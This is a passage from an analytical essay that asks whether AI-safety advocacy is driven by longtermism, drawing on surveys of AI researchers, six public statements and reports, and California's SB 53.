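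The two results are compatible, just as a doctor might put the chance of a new pandemic this decade at 5% and still name the shortage of nurses as her biggest worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* goes too far in answering "Our survey suggests not". The survey, which Karanam helped to run, shows only that few researchers put the threat first. That finding matters when campaigners present extinction as AI experts' greatest fear.

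Each side also criticises the other's methods. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the survey's estimates are too high. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with 4% for the later survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who report 7.6%. Both figures for the later survey are correct, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started it (7.6%) and the team kept 4,260 responses (4.3%).

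Neither survey provides much evidence about longtermism. The 3.4% who named existential risk might have been thinking of their own deaths, and researchers who gave the median answer of 5% may never have considered the distant future. Defenders can fairly use the 2023 survey to show that some concern exists outside the longtermist community. But most respondents do not work on AI safety, so their views can't show what motivates the people who do.

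### What public texts appeal to

Critics and defenders can both find texts that suit them, so it is better to pick the texts by a rule. The sample is the three best-known open statements since 2023, the best-known book calling for a halt, the latest scientific report commissioned by governments, and a prominent law on catastrophic risk in force in 2026. I count only the words that give each source's central reason for concern: the text people signed, the book's title and subtitle, the report's categories of risk, and the harm the law defines.

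The Future of Life Institute published two of the statements. In its open letter of March 2023, it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether we should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, and eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In its October 2025 statement, it called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. The third is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction.

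Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Its informal reviewers included Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford for many years, and David Autor, an economist who studies jobs. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

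| Text | People now alive | Coming generations | Cosmic future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Yes: propaganda, jobs, loss of control | Implied: "a flourishing future" | No |
| Extinction statement (2023) | Implied by extinction | Implied by extinction | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's book (2025) | Yes: everyone dies | Implied, since nobody is left | No |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Yes: livelihoods, freedom, security | Implied by extinction | No |
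| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes: misuse, accidents, social disruption | No | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | Yes: deaths, injuries, damage | No | No |

None of the six appeals to a cosmic future. The rule makes that result more likely, because slogans are too short to discuss one. Whole books would contain more appeals to the far future, such as the last page of *Superintelligence*. The sample also leaves out the federal bills and election advertising of 2026. But it is enough to show that Bostrom's arithmetic is a poor guide to what advocates tell the public.

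Public texts can't refute the charge that advocates have reasons they don't state. For example, the title of Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a threat to every reader, but he also hopes that our descendants will spread among the stars. He is presumably sincere about both, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone expects to die too.

The notes to the pause letter, which are a little more revealing than its text, cite *Superintelligence*, Carlsmith's report on AI that seeks power, and a paper that Gebru and Bender co-wrote on the dangers of language models. Gebru and her co-authors rejected the letter and attributed its focus on hypothetical risks to longtermism. The references show that the letter's drafters had read longtermist work, but not why more than 30,000 people signed it. Some may simply have been afraid of losing their jobs.

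### Campaigners and politicians

As the campaign for AI safety gains a wider range of supporters, its founders' philosophy becomes a weaker guide to what those supporters believe. Signatories of the 2025 superintelligence statement included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to Barack Obama. Critics would need a lot of evidence to show that these people share a view of population ethics.

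The organised campaigners are closer to the old community, though they don't agree with all of it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a technical community, focused on existential risk, that sounded the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal. It also contrasts how "AI safety insiders" and members of the public who oppose AI reacted to a violent attack. The insiders and PauseAI condemned it, while some of the others celebrated. If ordinary opponents of AI become the majority at protests, a survey of effective altruists will be weak evidence about the people marching.

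No comparable survey of politicians exists, but their laws show what they were willing to vote for. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. An accident that killed 51 people would be negligible by Bostrom's standards. Legislators who cared only about extinction would have had no reason to set the threshold so low, unless they needed to win over colleagues who cared about smaller disasters.

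One of the law's sponsoring organisations was the Secure AI Project, which Beckstead now heads. He may have supported the bill because rules that prevent small disasters also make extinction less likely, or because preventing 51 deaths matters to him in itself. We can't tell which from the text of the law, and legislators could vote for it without knowing.
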